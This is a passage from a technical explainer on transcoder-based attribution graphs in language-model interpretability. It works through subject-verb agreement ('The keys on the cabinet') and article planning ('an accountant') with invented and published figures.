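Here hₜ is the feature's total before JumpReLU, and A(s→t) is the direct effect of node s on node t. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for computing these graphs, point out that this makes the effects exact, whereas the gradient methods used with autoencoder features only estimate them. However, the effects are exact only under the freeze, so the sum leaves out any effect "keys" has on where a head attends. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, train transcoders with biases, which add a constant to the sum.

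The direct effects are the edges of the attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error vectors and one or more outputs. Token and error nodes have no incoming edges, so every path through the graph begins at one of them.

Inactive features do not appear in the graph. If the plural subject keeps a "singular verb" feature at zero, this may be an important reason why the model predicts "are", but the graph has no node for that feature. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for such features by comparing pairs of prompts and noting which features are active in only one. For agreement, the natural prompt to compare with the plural one is "The key on the cabinet".

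### Computing the edges

The direct effect of feature s on feature t is

A(s→t) = aₛ × Σ dₛ(ℓ) · J(ℓ) eₜ

The activation of s is aₛ, and eₜ is the encoder vector of t. The sum runs from the layer of s to the last layer before t, because s has a decoder vector dₛ(ℓ) for each of these layers. The matrix J(ℓ) maps a vector added at the position of s after layer ℓ to the resulting vector at the position of t. It is a sum over all routes between the two. On each route, every layer either passes the vector on unchanged or sends it through an attention head, which multiplies it by the recorded attention weight and the head's value-output matrix. If both features are at the same position and no head is involved, J(ℓ) leaves the vector unchanged apart from normalisation, and the sum reduces to the virtual weight.

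Suppose a "plural subject" feature at "keys" takes its input at layer 3, a "plural verb" feature at "cabinet" takes its input at layer 10, and the only head that links the two positions is in layer 6. The head copies what is in the stream after layer 5, so the subject feature's decoder vectors for layers 3, 4 and 5 can reach "cabinet", but those for layers 6 to 9 are added too late to be copied. If the products for layers 3, 4 and 5 are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, the weight of the connection is 0.7. With an activation of 5, the subject feature adds 3.5 to the verb feature's input.

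Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing how a small change in each earlier quantity affects a later one, adds up all the routes, so the researcher doesn't need to list them. The researcher starts it at the input of t, using t's encoder vector as the starting value, and treats the attention weights, the factors σ and all MLP outputs as constants. The remaining computation is linear, so the gradient holds for changes of any size and gives the exact weights. Backpropagation produces a vector at each earlier layer and position. The dot product of this vector with a feature's decoder vector there, times the feature's activation, is that layer's share of the edge.

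One backward pass gives all the edges into one node, so a complete graph takes one pass for each active feature and each output. At 88 active features per token, a five-word sentence needs about 440 passes. Longer texts need many more, so Ameisen and colleagues sometimes work backwards from the output and compute incoming edges only for the nodes that matter most so far. To keep their graphs for image generators from becoming far too large, Mazur and colleagues put the features they have found but not yet traced into additional error nodes, so that the sums stay correct.

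### "Are", or "are" minus "is"?

Building the graph also requires choosing which outputs to explain. By default, circuit-tracer takes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if those are enough to cover 95 percent of the probability. After "The keys on the cabinet", this set may well include "are" and "were", along with other continuations. A researcher can instead choose a single logit or any function of several, such as the difference between two.

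For agreement the difference is the better choice. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged, so a high logit for "are" means little on its own. A great deal of what raises it also raises "is". Two invented features show the effect:

| Feature | Adds to "are" | Adds to "is" | Adds to "are" minus "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A verb comes next" | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| "Plural verb" | 2 | −1 | 3 |

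In a graph for the logit of "are", the first feature looks three times as important as the second, although it has nothing to do with number. In a graph for the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", its direct effect is zero. It can still appear there if it feeds the "plural verb" feature, and in a real model it will rarely favour both verbs by exactly the same amount. The difference graph explains the choice between the two forms, which is what agreement consists of, but it leaves out why the model predicts a form of "be" at all.

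### An invented graph for "The keys on the cabinet"

Hanna and colleagues published a graph of this sentence for Gemma-2-2B. A much smaller one with invented numbers is enough to follow the arithmetic. It has three features, one error node, and the difference between "are" and "is" as its output:

- "Plural subject" is active at "keys" with a value of 5, all of it from the token "keys".
- "Singular attractor" is active at "cabinet" with a value of 2, all of it from the token "cabinet".
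- "Plural verb" is active at "cabinet", in a later layer than the other two.
- The error node belongs to a middle layer at "cabinet".

Each edge into the last feature or the output equals the source's activation times the connection's weight. An error node has no activation, so each of its edges is a single number.

| From | To "plural verb" | To "are" minus "is" |
|---|---|---|
| Plural subject | 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 | 5 × 0.16 = 0.8 |
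| Singular attractor | 2 × (−0.5) = −1.0 | 2 × (−0.4) = −0.8 |
| Error node | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Plural verb | | 3 × 1 = 3.0 |
| Total | 3.0 | 3.4 |

The first column adds up to 3, which is the activation of "plural verb". The second adds up to a logit difference of 3.4, so "are" is about 30 times as probable as "is".

The edge of 3.0 from "plural verb" to the output doesn't show where those three units came from. Splitting it among the feature's own inputs gives a contribution for each complete path:

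| Path | Contribution |
|---|---|
| "keys" → plural subject → plural verb → output | 3.5 |
| "keys" → plural subject → output | 0.8 |
| "cabinet" → singular attractor → plural verb → output | −1.0 |
| "cabinet" → singular attractor → output | −0.8 |
| error → plural verb → output | 0.5 |
| error → output | 0.4 |

The subject contributes 4.3 in total, the attractor subtracts 1.8, and a source that nobody can interpret adds 0.9, which again gives 3.4. The direct paths from the two nouns to the output go through attention heads or the residual stream without passing through another feature.

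The path contributions describe what happened in this sentence, but they may not correctly predict what would happen if a researcher switched off a feature. Without "plural subject", the input to "plural verb" would be −1.0 + 0.5 = −0.5. Since a feature can't have a negative activation, "plural verb" would be zero, and the logit difference would be −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4. Subtracting the subject's contribution of 4.3 gives −0.9 instead. The model would choose "is" in either case, but by a smaller margin than the subtraction predicts.

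### Influence and pruning

Real graphs are far too large to look at. Ameisen and colleagues report that even short prompts can produce millions of edges. They rank the nodes by their influence on the output over all paths, and for this they ignore signs. Each edge becomes a share of the total input of the node it leads to:

Â(t, s) = |A(s→t)| / (sum of |A| over all edges into t)

The strength of a path is the product of its shares. Adding up all paths of all lengths gives the influence of every node on every other:

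B = Â + Â² + Â³ + … = (I − Â)⁻¹ − I

Here Â² contains the paths with two edges, Â³ those with three, and so on, and I is the identity matrix. In the invented graph, the absolute values of the inputs to the output add up to 5, as do those of the inputs to "plural verb". The shares into the output are 0.60 for "plural verb", 0.16 each for "plural subject" and "singular attractor", and 0.08 for the error. The shares into "plural verb" are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10.

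| Node | Influence on the output |
|---|---|
| Plural verb | 0.60 |
| Plural subject | 0.16 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.58 |
| Token "keys" | 0.58 |
| Singular attractor | 0.16 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.28 |
| Token "cabinet" | 0.28 |
| Error node | 0.08 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.14 |

The attractor has an influence of 0.28 even though it makes the verb the model predicted less likely, because influence measures the size of a node's effect regardless of its direction.

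Pruning keeps the top-ranked nodes whose combined influence stays within a threshold, by default 80 percent of the total. It then prunes the edges the same way, scoring each by its share times the influence of the node it leads to, with a default threshold of 98 percent. The *circuit-tracer* page on the Python Package Index (PyPI) lists the same defaults. Ameisen and colleagues found that pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

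The influences in the invented graph add up to 2.46, and "plural verb", "plural subject" and "keys" together account for 72 percent of that. Adding the attractor would bring the total to 83 percent, so the default threshold removes it, even though it is the only thing that makes the sentence hard. A threshold of 95 percent would keep both the attractor and "cabinet" and drop only the error node. A real graph spreads its influence over many more nodes and is less sensitive to any one of them, but the example is a reason to check more than one threshold before concluding that an attractor played no part. For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues got 236 nodes at a threshold of 95 percent and 55 at 80 percent.

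Training the transcoder to use fewer active features also makes the graph smaller. In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared this sparse training with pruning on GPT-2 and found that combining them works best. They recommend training a transcoder with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the excess.

### Supernodes

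Even after pruning, several features often play nearly the same role. On the word "Digital", the research model had three active features for the word in different cases and contexts, and all three had positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues group such features into a supernode, drawn as a single box. If "plural subject" in the invented graph were three features that add 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 to "plural verb", their supernode would still add a total of 3.5.

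When the target is also a group, the researchers calculate what share of each member's input comes from the source group, then average these shares. They give more weight to members that receive more of their input from outside their own group.

Researchers group the features by hand, because none of the automatic methods that Ameisen and colleagues tried worked well enough in every case. A researcher who expects to find a plural-subject group can probably assemble one from features that also respond to other things, and Ameisen and colleagues do include features with several meanings if one of them fits. They don't measure how much of the behaviour their final diagrams explain, because they leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting.

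### Two scores for a graph

Two numbers describe how much of a graph consists of features and how much consists of errors. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines them as follows.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that begins at input tokens. Every path begins at a token or an error node, so the rest of the influence begins at error nodes. In the invented graph, the replacement score is 0.58 + 0.28 = 0.86.

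The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each node with incoming edges, it takes the fraction of the input that comes from anything except error nodes. It then averages these fractions, weighting each node by its influence and giving the output a weight of 1:

completeness = (1 × 0.92 + 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.58 × 1 + 0.28 × 1) / (1 + 0.60 + 0.58 + 0.28) ≈ 0.94

There is one term each for the output, "plural verb", "plural subject" and "singular attractor". The completeness score is usually higher than the replacement score because a path counts towards replacement only if it has no errors all the way back to a token. If 90 percent of the input is free of errors at each of four successive steps, only 66 percent is free of errors across all four.

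The graph's completeness score involves no ablation, and a perfect graph scores 1. Marks and colleagues used the same name for an ablation measure on which a perfect circuit scores 0. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the word in both senses, so readers have to check which is meant.

Zhuo and colleagues measured replacement and completeness scores for Qwen3-8B on 100 ordinary text prompts. Their best transcoder scored 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement, so 38 percent of the influence on the output came from errors. Draye and colleagues report about 0.8 for replacement and about 0.95 for completeness on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. None of these scores are for agreement sentences.

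A high score is easy to overrate for three reasons. First, it depends on the number of active features. In the comparison by Zhuo and colleagues, the transcoder with the worst reconstruction had the second-best replacement score, apparently because it had 452 active features per token and the others had 360 or fewer. Second, the scores don't test how well the transcoder works on its own. Shabalin and Piotrowski classify the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction, and separately measure how closely the full replacement model's predictions match the original's. When Lindsey and colleagues trained a GPT-2 transcoder further to match the model's predictions, the mismatch fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score got worse, falling from 0.723 to 0.705. Third, the scores depend on which nodes are counted. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025)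 counts only features that belong to a supernode, so its scores can't be compared with those for a whole graph.

### Per-layer or cross-layer

Every step from the local replacement model onwards also works with per-layer transcoders. Each feature then has a single decoder vector, so the sum over layers in the edge formula has only one term.

However, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps long with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, where the cross-layer graph had only features in layer 1. A per-layer graph of an agreement sentence would probably show a similar chain of plural features at "keys", although nobody has measured path lengths for agreement. Shorter paths are easier to follow and less likely to be broken by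 a single missing feature. But the chain may be part of how the model really works, in which case the cross-layer graph omits real steps.

Cross-layer graphs also tend to contain less error. On a sentence about telephone interviews, Ameisen and colleagues found replacement scores of 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for per-layer ones with the same total number of features. Completeness barely differed, at 0.80 and 0.78. This comparison gives the cross-layer version an advantage because it has many more decoder vectors. Lindsey and colleagues gave both types roughly the same number of parameters on GPT-2, with 131,072 features per layer for the per-layer transcoders and 32,768 for the cross-layer one. The cross-layer version still generally had the better replacement score for a given number of active features, but they describe the per-layer results as not dramatically worse.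 The skip transcoder, which adds a linear path to a per-layer transcoder, had looked like a substitute that needed less compute. It reduced the reconstruction error on GPT-2 as expected but didn't improve the replacement scores.

Cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute to train because they have many decoders. With L layers and the same number of features in each, a set of per-layer transcoders has L decoder matrices, while a cross-layer transcoder has L(L + 1)/2. For Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, that is 26 versus 351. All layers of a cross-layer transcoder must also train at once, while per-layer transcoders can train separately. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma-2-2B takes about 210 hours on one H100 GPU. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features and three times as much text, they estimate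 about 3,800 hours. With equal training compute, they found cross-layer transcoders better than per-layer ones on some measures and about the same on others.

Training a cross-layer transcoder now takes less compute and storage. Draye and colleagues trained one with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s, and compressed the stored activations from around 20 terabytes to 4. Zhuo and colleagues fix the total number of active features per token, but their distribution over the layers is learned during training. Knowing the total in advance allowed them to skip the inactive decoder vectors, which made each training step 2.9 times as fast. They have published their transcoder for Qwen3-8B. The circuit-tracer library lists both cross-layer and per-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, but only per-layer ones for Gemma 3, so the choice often depends on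 which model a researcher wants to study.

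## What does the published graph of "The keys on the cabinet" show?

The graph suggests that Gemma-2-2B has a feature for the end of a plural subject, which would help explain how the model can still predict a plural verb after the singular noun "cabinet". Hanna and colleagues published the graph in 2025 as the first figure of their paper on circuit-tracer. They didn't test this interpretation there, and the paper's case studies use other prompts. The evidence is thin because it comes from one sentence and one model, and people assigned the labels by hand.

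### What is in the figure

The left side of the figure is a circuit for Gemma-2-2B's prediction after "The keys on the cabinet". It runs from the words of the prompt to the output, and the features in between are grouped into labelled supernodes. The right side lists the tokens that a single feature makes most and least likely, and highlights the words in sample texts where that feature is most active. Hanna and colleagues write that this feature "appears to fire on the ends of plural noun subjects".

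The paper doesn't analyse the graph any further. It gives no replacement or completeness score, so readers can't tell how much of the prediction comes from error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues found that many graphs had too much error for them to trace the important circuits.

It is also unclear which transcoders the graph uses. Hanna and colleagues list three sets for Gemma-2-2B: the per-layer transcoders from Gemma Scope, and two cross-layer sets with about 426,000 and 2.5 million features. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced the library in May, states that its Gemma graphs used the Gemma Scope set. But Hanna and colleagues' paper came out in November, and one of its case studies uses the larger cross-layer set. The caption also calls the pictured feature an SAE feature, which is probably loose wording, because the library builds its graphs from transcoders.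 The choice of transcoders affects how to read the graph, because per-layer transcoders tend to repeat a feature from layer to layer.

It is also unclear which output the graph explains. Comparing "are" with "is" requires tracing the difference between their logits. The paper mentions this method, but the library only added it in February 2026, according to its version history, Decode Research's *Releases*. The published graph therefore probably explains the most likely next words one at a time, and some of its features may help predict a verb without favouring the singular or the plural.

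### What could make the feature active

The subject is the whole phrase "the keys on the cabinet", which ends at "cabinet", where the model has to choose the verb. If the feature is active there, the information that the subject is plural has already reached the attractor's position, and later layers only have to turn it into a preference for "are". A simple plural-noun feature would be active at "keys" and would not explain the harder step of carrying that information to "cabinet".

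The sample texts may not be enough to tell whether the feature marks plural nouns or the ends of plural subjects. Many subjects are short, so a plural subject often ends in a plural noun, as in "The parents". The model also processes text from left to right, so at "keys" the next word could still be "are" or "on". The feature can therefore indicate at most that a plural subject could end at the current word. It should be active at "keys" and "cabinet", but not at the words between them.

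The feature might also predict a plural verb. Verbs usually follow their subjects, so such a feature would be active in nearly the same places. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a similar confusion on Neuronpedia, Lin's website for browsing features, where language models write the labels. One feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B was labelled "citation numbers", although the next token in each of its sample texts was "8". Lin's newer method, which also shows the labelling model the tokens that come next, labelled it "say 8".

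Lin warns that the newer method may miss patterns over longer stretches of text because it often works from lists of single words, though he had not yet seen this happen. This matters for agreement because a list such as "cabinet", "door" and "garden" contains nothing plural, even if every word on it came at the end of a plural subject like "The keys on the cabinet".

Six short texts would separate the main explanations. The table shows whether each explanation predicts that the feature is active at the last word.

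| Text | A plural subject ends here | This word is a plural noun | Some noun so far is plural | A plural verb comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys on the cabinet | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The key on the cabinets | no | yes | yes | no |
| The key and the cabinet | yes | no | no | yes |
| She lost the keys to the cabinet | no | no | yes | no |
| Were the keys to the cabinet | yes | no | yes | no |
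| The keys on the cabinet often | no | no | yes | yes |

The last two rows are the most useful because they separate the end of the subject from the expectation of a plural verb. In "Were the keys to the cabinet", the verb has already appeared when the subject ends. In "The keys on the cabinet often", the subject is over and the verb is still to come. "The key and the cabinet" is a plural subject with no plural noun, so a feature that is active at its last word can't depend on plural endings.

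A researcher would also need "The key on the cabinet" as a baseline, since a feature that is equally active there marks the ends of subjects regardless of number. Each text should be tested with many different nouns, in case the feature responds only to certain words.

### How the library tests a circuit

These controls would show when the feature is active, but not whether it affects which verb Gemma outputs. To test this, researchers change the feature's activation and check whether the output changes as expected from the circuit. In circuit-tracer, the researcher specifies a layer, a token position, a feature and a new value, and the library returns the resulting logits.

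Hanna and colleagues did this for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a group of Texas features between "Dallas" and "Austin", and the graph for a similar prompt about Oakland had California features in the same position. In the Dallas prompt, the researchers multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value. They intervened only in layers 16 to 21, late enough for all the changed features to have an effect. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44 to 9 percent, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30 percent.

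Their other case study used the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", which means "Fact: Michael Jordan plays". The graph had separate features for basketball and for Spanish. Gemma normally continued the prompt with "baloncesto en la NBA". When the researchers set the Spanish features to −2 times their original value throughout the text, Gemma produced "basket for the Boston Celtics".

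An equivalent test of the keys graph would suppress the plural-subject features at "cabinet" and activate the corresponding features from "The key on the cabinet". If the labels are right, the model should switch from "are" to "is", from "were" to "was", and from "have" to "has". The total probability of a verb should stay about the same. If it fell sharply, the features would be doing more than representing number.

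Transcoder features are never negative in normal use, so multiplying one by −4 puts the model in a state that no ordinary text produces. A successful intervention at that strength shows that the feature can steer the output, but not that it normally does. Setting the feature to zero, or to its value in the singular sentence, would better test its usual role.

Neuronpedia now supports such experiments in the browser. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) describes one on the Dallas graph. When Lin suppressed the group of features for "capital", the model answered "Texas". When he suppressed the Texas group instead, it answered "Albany", the capital of New York. He considers this strong evidence for the circuit, but not proof.

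Researchers rely on these checks partly because the standard faithfulness test works poorly for very small circuits. Hanna points out in *Fellowship Proposal* that all the features in a readable circuit may matter to the model, yet the behaviour can still disappear when everything else is ablated. He describes the checks on individual nodes as ad hoc and without a common standard. His proposed benchmark would include small models trained to use a known circuit, so that researchers could compare it with the circuit they find.

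### Comparison with the autoencoder circuits

A feature for the end of a plural subject would fit well with the autoencoder circuits that Marks and colleagues found. Their Gemma circuit has features that track the number of a noun phrase, and their Pythia circuit has features that mark the boundaries of a relative clause. The feature in the keys graph seems to respond to both number and a boundary.

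The new feature could also complement one of the trackers in Gemma, which is active throughout a plural phrase except on a singular noun inside it, and so would be inactive at "cabinet". If the label in the keys graph is right, the new feature is active at exactly that word. Measuring both features on the same sentences would test this, and would be fairly easy because both come from Gemma-2-2B.

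Researchers have found related features in sentences whose subject is hard to identify. In "Because the suspect changed the file", the file can be what the suspect changed or the subject of the next verb, as in "Because the suspect changed, the file was discarded". Lindsey and colleagues report that transcoder circuits for Llama-3.2-1B contain features for "this token ends a clause" and "this token is a sentence's subject". Hanna shows an autoencoder circuit for "After the politician signed the bill" with groups labelled "subject nouns" and "subordinate clause end detectors". Some of its features favour a comma next, which makes "the bill" the object, and others favour "was", which makes it the subject. Features for subjects and clause boundaries appear with both transcoders and autoencoders. Because these sentences don't test grammatical number, they support only part of the explanation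 for "The keys on the cabinet".

Transcoders add exact edges, as long as attention and normalisation stay fixed. A researcher could read off how much of the plural-subject feature's input comes from "keys", how much "cabinet" adds or subtracts, and how much comes from error nodes.

Such a breakdown can show several routes at once. In the Dallas graph, Lindsey and colleagues found one route through the Texas features and others that led directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". The keys graph could show whether most of the plural signal reaches the verb through the phrase-end feature or through a more direct connection from "keys". Hanna and colleagues' paper doesn't include this breakdown, so it doesn't use the main advantage of transcoders for this sentence.

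Circuit-tracer also needs only one prompt, whereas Marks and colleagues needed a set of sentence pairs. Using one prompt is convenient, but swapping the subject's number in the pairs removed anything that was the same for singular and plural, such as the general expectation of a verb. A single graph includes these shared elements unless the researcher traces the logit difference.

### Other graphs, and the missing benchmark

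Making another agreement graph takes little effort. Neuronpedia can generate one for Gemma-2-2B in a few seconds, and Hanna and colleagues designed the library to handle models of up to 14 billion parameters. Users had generated almost 5,000 graphs on the site by June 2025, according to Lin, and over 7,000 by August, according to Lindsey and colleagues. Some of these may well be of agreement sentences, but the example on Neuronpedia's public graph page is the Dallas prompt. A graph that nobody has labelled or tested adds little evidence. Anthropic also released some graphs its researchers had not yet analysed, to encourage others to study them.

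Older graphs of other models may need recomputing. Decode Research notes that until January 2026, a bug made the error nodes too large in graphs built with skip transcoders. The bug affected some graphs of Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma 3. An agreement graph built before the fix could make the transcoder look worse than it was.

Tracing transcoder circuits across the whole agreement benchmark would give much stronger evidence than one graph. Arora and colleagues ran the benchmark with neurons and autoencoders, but not with transcoders. Doing so is hard partly because people still do most of the labelling and grouping by hand, which is manageable for one sentence but not for 300 pairs of each type. Hanna and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows how to combine circuits from many prompts into one account of a task.

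*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* proposes reducing the manual work by running a set of related prompts, measuring how each feature responds, and grouping features that respond alike. People then only have to check the list of concepts that the prompts target. A post on the same project, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, reports tests on Gemma-2-2B with short factual prompts. The project had not yet used interventions to check the groups, and the post expresses low confidence that the method would work unchanged on larger models or long chains of reasoning. For agreement, the six control texts in the table could serve as a first set of probe prompts.

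## Which other kinds of agreement have been traced with transcoders?

The best transcoder evidence on agreement comes from words that have to match a later word. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the model has to choose "an" before writing "accountant". Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen studied four tasks of this kind in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They found features for the coming word, and changing those features changed the choice between "a" and "an" and between "is" and "are". Their results for Chinese measure words were mixed, and those for Spanish "el" and "la" were mostly negative. Three of the tasks have hundreds of sentences each, while the published graph of "The keys on the cabinet" covers a single sentence.

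### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

In "The keys on the cabinet", the plural subject is already in the text when the model chooses the verb. In the accountant sentence, the article depends on a word that comes after it, so at "is" the model has to infer "accountant" and use this to choose the article. Hanna and Ameisen call this latent planning and set two conditions for it. An internal representation must cause the model to produce a specific later word, and it must also cause the model to produce earlier words that fit. "The capital of Texas is Austin" would probably fail the second condition. A model may well represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", but it doesn't need that representation to write "is".

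The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the first sound of the next word, whether or not that word is the noun. We write "an accountant" but "a good accountant", and "an hour" but "a university". This is not agreement in the strict sense, because syntactic agreement depends on a grammatical property such as number or gender.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, tested without transcoders whether models choose "a" or "an" by a word's sound or its spelling. They trained a classifier on the input vectors of about 9,000 words per model whose sound and spelling agree, such as "apple" and "banana", and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". The classifier got all 41 exceptions right for Llama-3.2-3B, 39 of 41 for Qwen2.5-3B and 49 of 50 for Gemma 3 1B, so the vectors contain more than the first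 letter. But Kim and Lee labeled the words by whether they follow "a" or "an" in Wikipedia, so the classifier may have learned which article a word takes rather than whether it begins with a vowel sound. In line with this, changing the same component of a word's vector had only weak and inconsistent effects on the models' answers when they were asked whether the word begins with a vowel sound.

### The sentences and the models

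| Task | Example | Correct word | Coming word | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant | 458 |
| "is" or "are" | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 | 360 |
| "el" or "la" | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el | pulpo (octopus) | 411 |
| Measure words | He saw four farmers with four (in Chinese) | 头 (head) | cows | 10 |

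In the article task, the correct article is "a" in 353 sentences and "an" in 105. A model that always answered "a" would be right 77 percent of the time, so Hanna and Ameisen report recall separately for each word. Recall for "an" is the share of "an" sentences on which the model predicts "an".

They studied five Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, using per-layer transcoders with 163,840 features each. For the article task, they put one solved example before each sentence because the models did not recognise the format without it. For the "is" and "are" task, they asked the models to repeat and complete the sentence, and switched off Qwen's reasoning mode so the models couldn't write out the subtraction first.

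They then built attribution graphs as described earlier, keeping at most the 7,500 most influential features. The graphs explain each of the most likely next words separately, not the difference between the two candidates.

### Larger models do better

All five models did well on the more common word of each English pair. The less common word separated them:

| Model size | Recall for "an" | Recall for "is" |
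|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | zero, always "a" | mostly fail |
| 4B | intermediate | just below chance |
| 8B | intermediate, higher than 4B | perfect |
| 14B | above 0.8 | perfect |

The paper's main text states that every model under 14B fails to choose the right verb, but its results appendix reports a perfect score for the 8B model.

The small models fail even though they can do the arithmetic. When the prompt included the verb, even the wrong one, they nearly always gave the correct number, which led to sentences like "there are 1 dog". In the 14B model and a 32B model, the verb also constrains the number that follows it. These models did much worse after a wrong verb, and after "is" they tended to write "1" even when the subtraction gave a different answer.

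Performance depends on instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) as well as size. The models in the table are instruction-tuned. Their base versions, which lack this training, were slightly better at "an" from 1.7B upwards but much worse at "is". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the article task resembles ordinary text, while the number task involves mathematics, which instruction tuning emphasises.

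In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found signs of the same ability in much smaller models. They used questions whose answers need different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". For each pair of nouns, they computed the average difference in activations between the two sets of questions and added it to the activations at one position near the end of a new question. Pushing a model towards a noun like "heart" made "a" more common and "an" less common in its answers. This worked in all 23 models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters.

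The two findings are compatible because Maar and colleagues measured whether adding a vector shifts the article, while Hanna and Ameisen measured whether the model gets the article right without intervention. The answers to questions about hearts and eyes differ in both noun and article, so the added vector may contain a preference for "a" as well as the noun. A researcher has to separate the two to find out whether the noun itself leads to the article, and transcoders can do this.

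### Features for a word that isn't there yet

In the 14B model's graph for the accountant sentence, features for accounting are active at "is". They activate features that make the beginning of "accountant" more likely. These in turn activate features that Hanna and Ameisen label "say a/an", which raise the logit of "an". The accounting features appear to represent the word and don't seem specific to planning.

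Reading hundreds of graphs by hand would take too long, so the researchers wrote a rule to find planning features. A feature qualifies if it is active at the last word of the prompt and meets one of two conditions. Either it directly raises the logit of the upcoming word or its beginning, or that word occurs in at least five of the ten texts that activate the feature most. The rule found mostly the same features as a search by hand.

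They first measured how much of the influence from the input to the output passes through the planning features. The share was higher when a model correctly chose "an" than when it wrongly chose "a". For sentences that need "a", the difference was smaller and reversed, although these sentences had about as many planning features. The share was never large. The researchers think much of the influence passes through features that call for either "a" or "an". A graph of the logit difference would have given these features less weight.

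### Setting the features to zero or multiplying them by five

The researchers also changed the planning features directly. They set them to zero in sentences where a model chose the right article, and multiplied them by five in sentences where it chose the wrong one. They then measured the change in the probability of the right article.

Zeroing the features reduced the probability of "an" in sentences that need it, and multiplying them by five raised it sharply. In sentences that need "a", neither change had much effect.

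As a control, they changed the same number of randomly chosen features active at the same word. Zeroing these features sometimes did some harm, but multiplying them by five didn't help. This makes it unlikely that just any large disturbance would produce "an". However, the random features may have had much less influence on the output to begin with. A stricter control would be to boost the features for another profession, such as "teacher", in the accountant sentence and check that "an" does not become more likely.

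The results for "a" and "an" probably differ because "a" is the default. It is far more common in English, so a model will predict "a" if it has only enough information to predict an article. Removing the "teacher" feature therefore still leaves the right answer, while removing the "accountant" feature takes away the model's basis for predicting "an". The multiplication test also left little room for improvement on "a", since every model's recall for it was already above 0.8.

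Kim and Lee found the same default using artificial words. They created 500 of them by sampling input vectors that resemble those of real words, and varied only the component that their classifier had identified. They then had three models translate a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ___", with an artificial word in the gap. All three strongly preferred "a" when the component had a value typical of words that begin with a consonant, and preferred "an", but less strongly, when it had a value typical of words that begin with a vowel. The models had not seen these words in training, so memorised pairs of article and noun can't explain the result.

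About three quarters of the sentences need "a", and a model could get nearly all of these right by defaulting to "a" without looking ahead. This limits what the interventions can show about agreement. The features for the coming noun are also present in these sentences, but there is little evidence that the model uses them to choose the article.

The multiplication test also suggests why the 4B and 8B models often fail. Boosting the planning features corrects many of their errors, so the later steps of the circuit must already work to some extent, and the problem may lie in the planning features themselves. Counts of active planning features are consistent with this. On "an" sentences, the 4B and 8B models had many such features when they were right and far fewer when they were wrong. The two smallest models had few in either case, and the 14B model had many in both. Hanna and Ameisen did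 not check whether the connections to later features are also weaker in the mid-sized models.

### Does the effect go through "say an" features?

The accountant feature could raise the logit of "an" in two ways. It might do so directly, through its decoder vector, which would be enough to produce the right word when combined with features that raise the logits of both articles. Or it might activate a later "say an" feature, which then raises the logit.

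To tell these apart, the researchers repeated the interventions while holding all other features at their original values, so that only the direct effect could reach the output. As an invented example of what this test detects, suppose the model prefers "a" by 1 logit when it has no information about the noun. Each unit of activation of the "accountant" feature raises the logit of "an" relative to "a" by 0.1. It also adds 0.5 to the input of the "say an" feature, which has a bias of −0.5 and adds 1 logit in favor of "an" per unit of its own activation.

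| Case | "Accountant" | "Say an" | "An" minus "a" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 4 | 1.5 | 0.9 | an |
| Set to zero | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | a |
| Set to zero, others frozen | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | an |
| Model is wrong | 1 | 0 | −0.9 | a |
| Multiplied by five | 5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | an |
| Multiplied by five, others frozen | 5 | 0 | −0.5 | a |

In this example, most of the effect goes through the "say an" feature, so freezing that feature prevents the article from changing. If most of the effect were direct, freezing the feature would make little difference.

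The real results resembled the example. When the other features were frozen, zeroing the planning features did much less harm, and multiplying them by five lowered the probability of the right article about as often as it raised it. The direct effect therefore can't explain the main result, so much of the effect must pass through later features. The test doesn't show which ones, because it froze them all at once. The "say a/an" features are the obvious candidates because they appear at the right place in the graphs, but freezing or zeroing only those features would be a better test.

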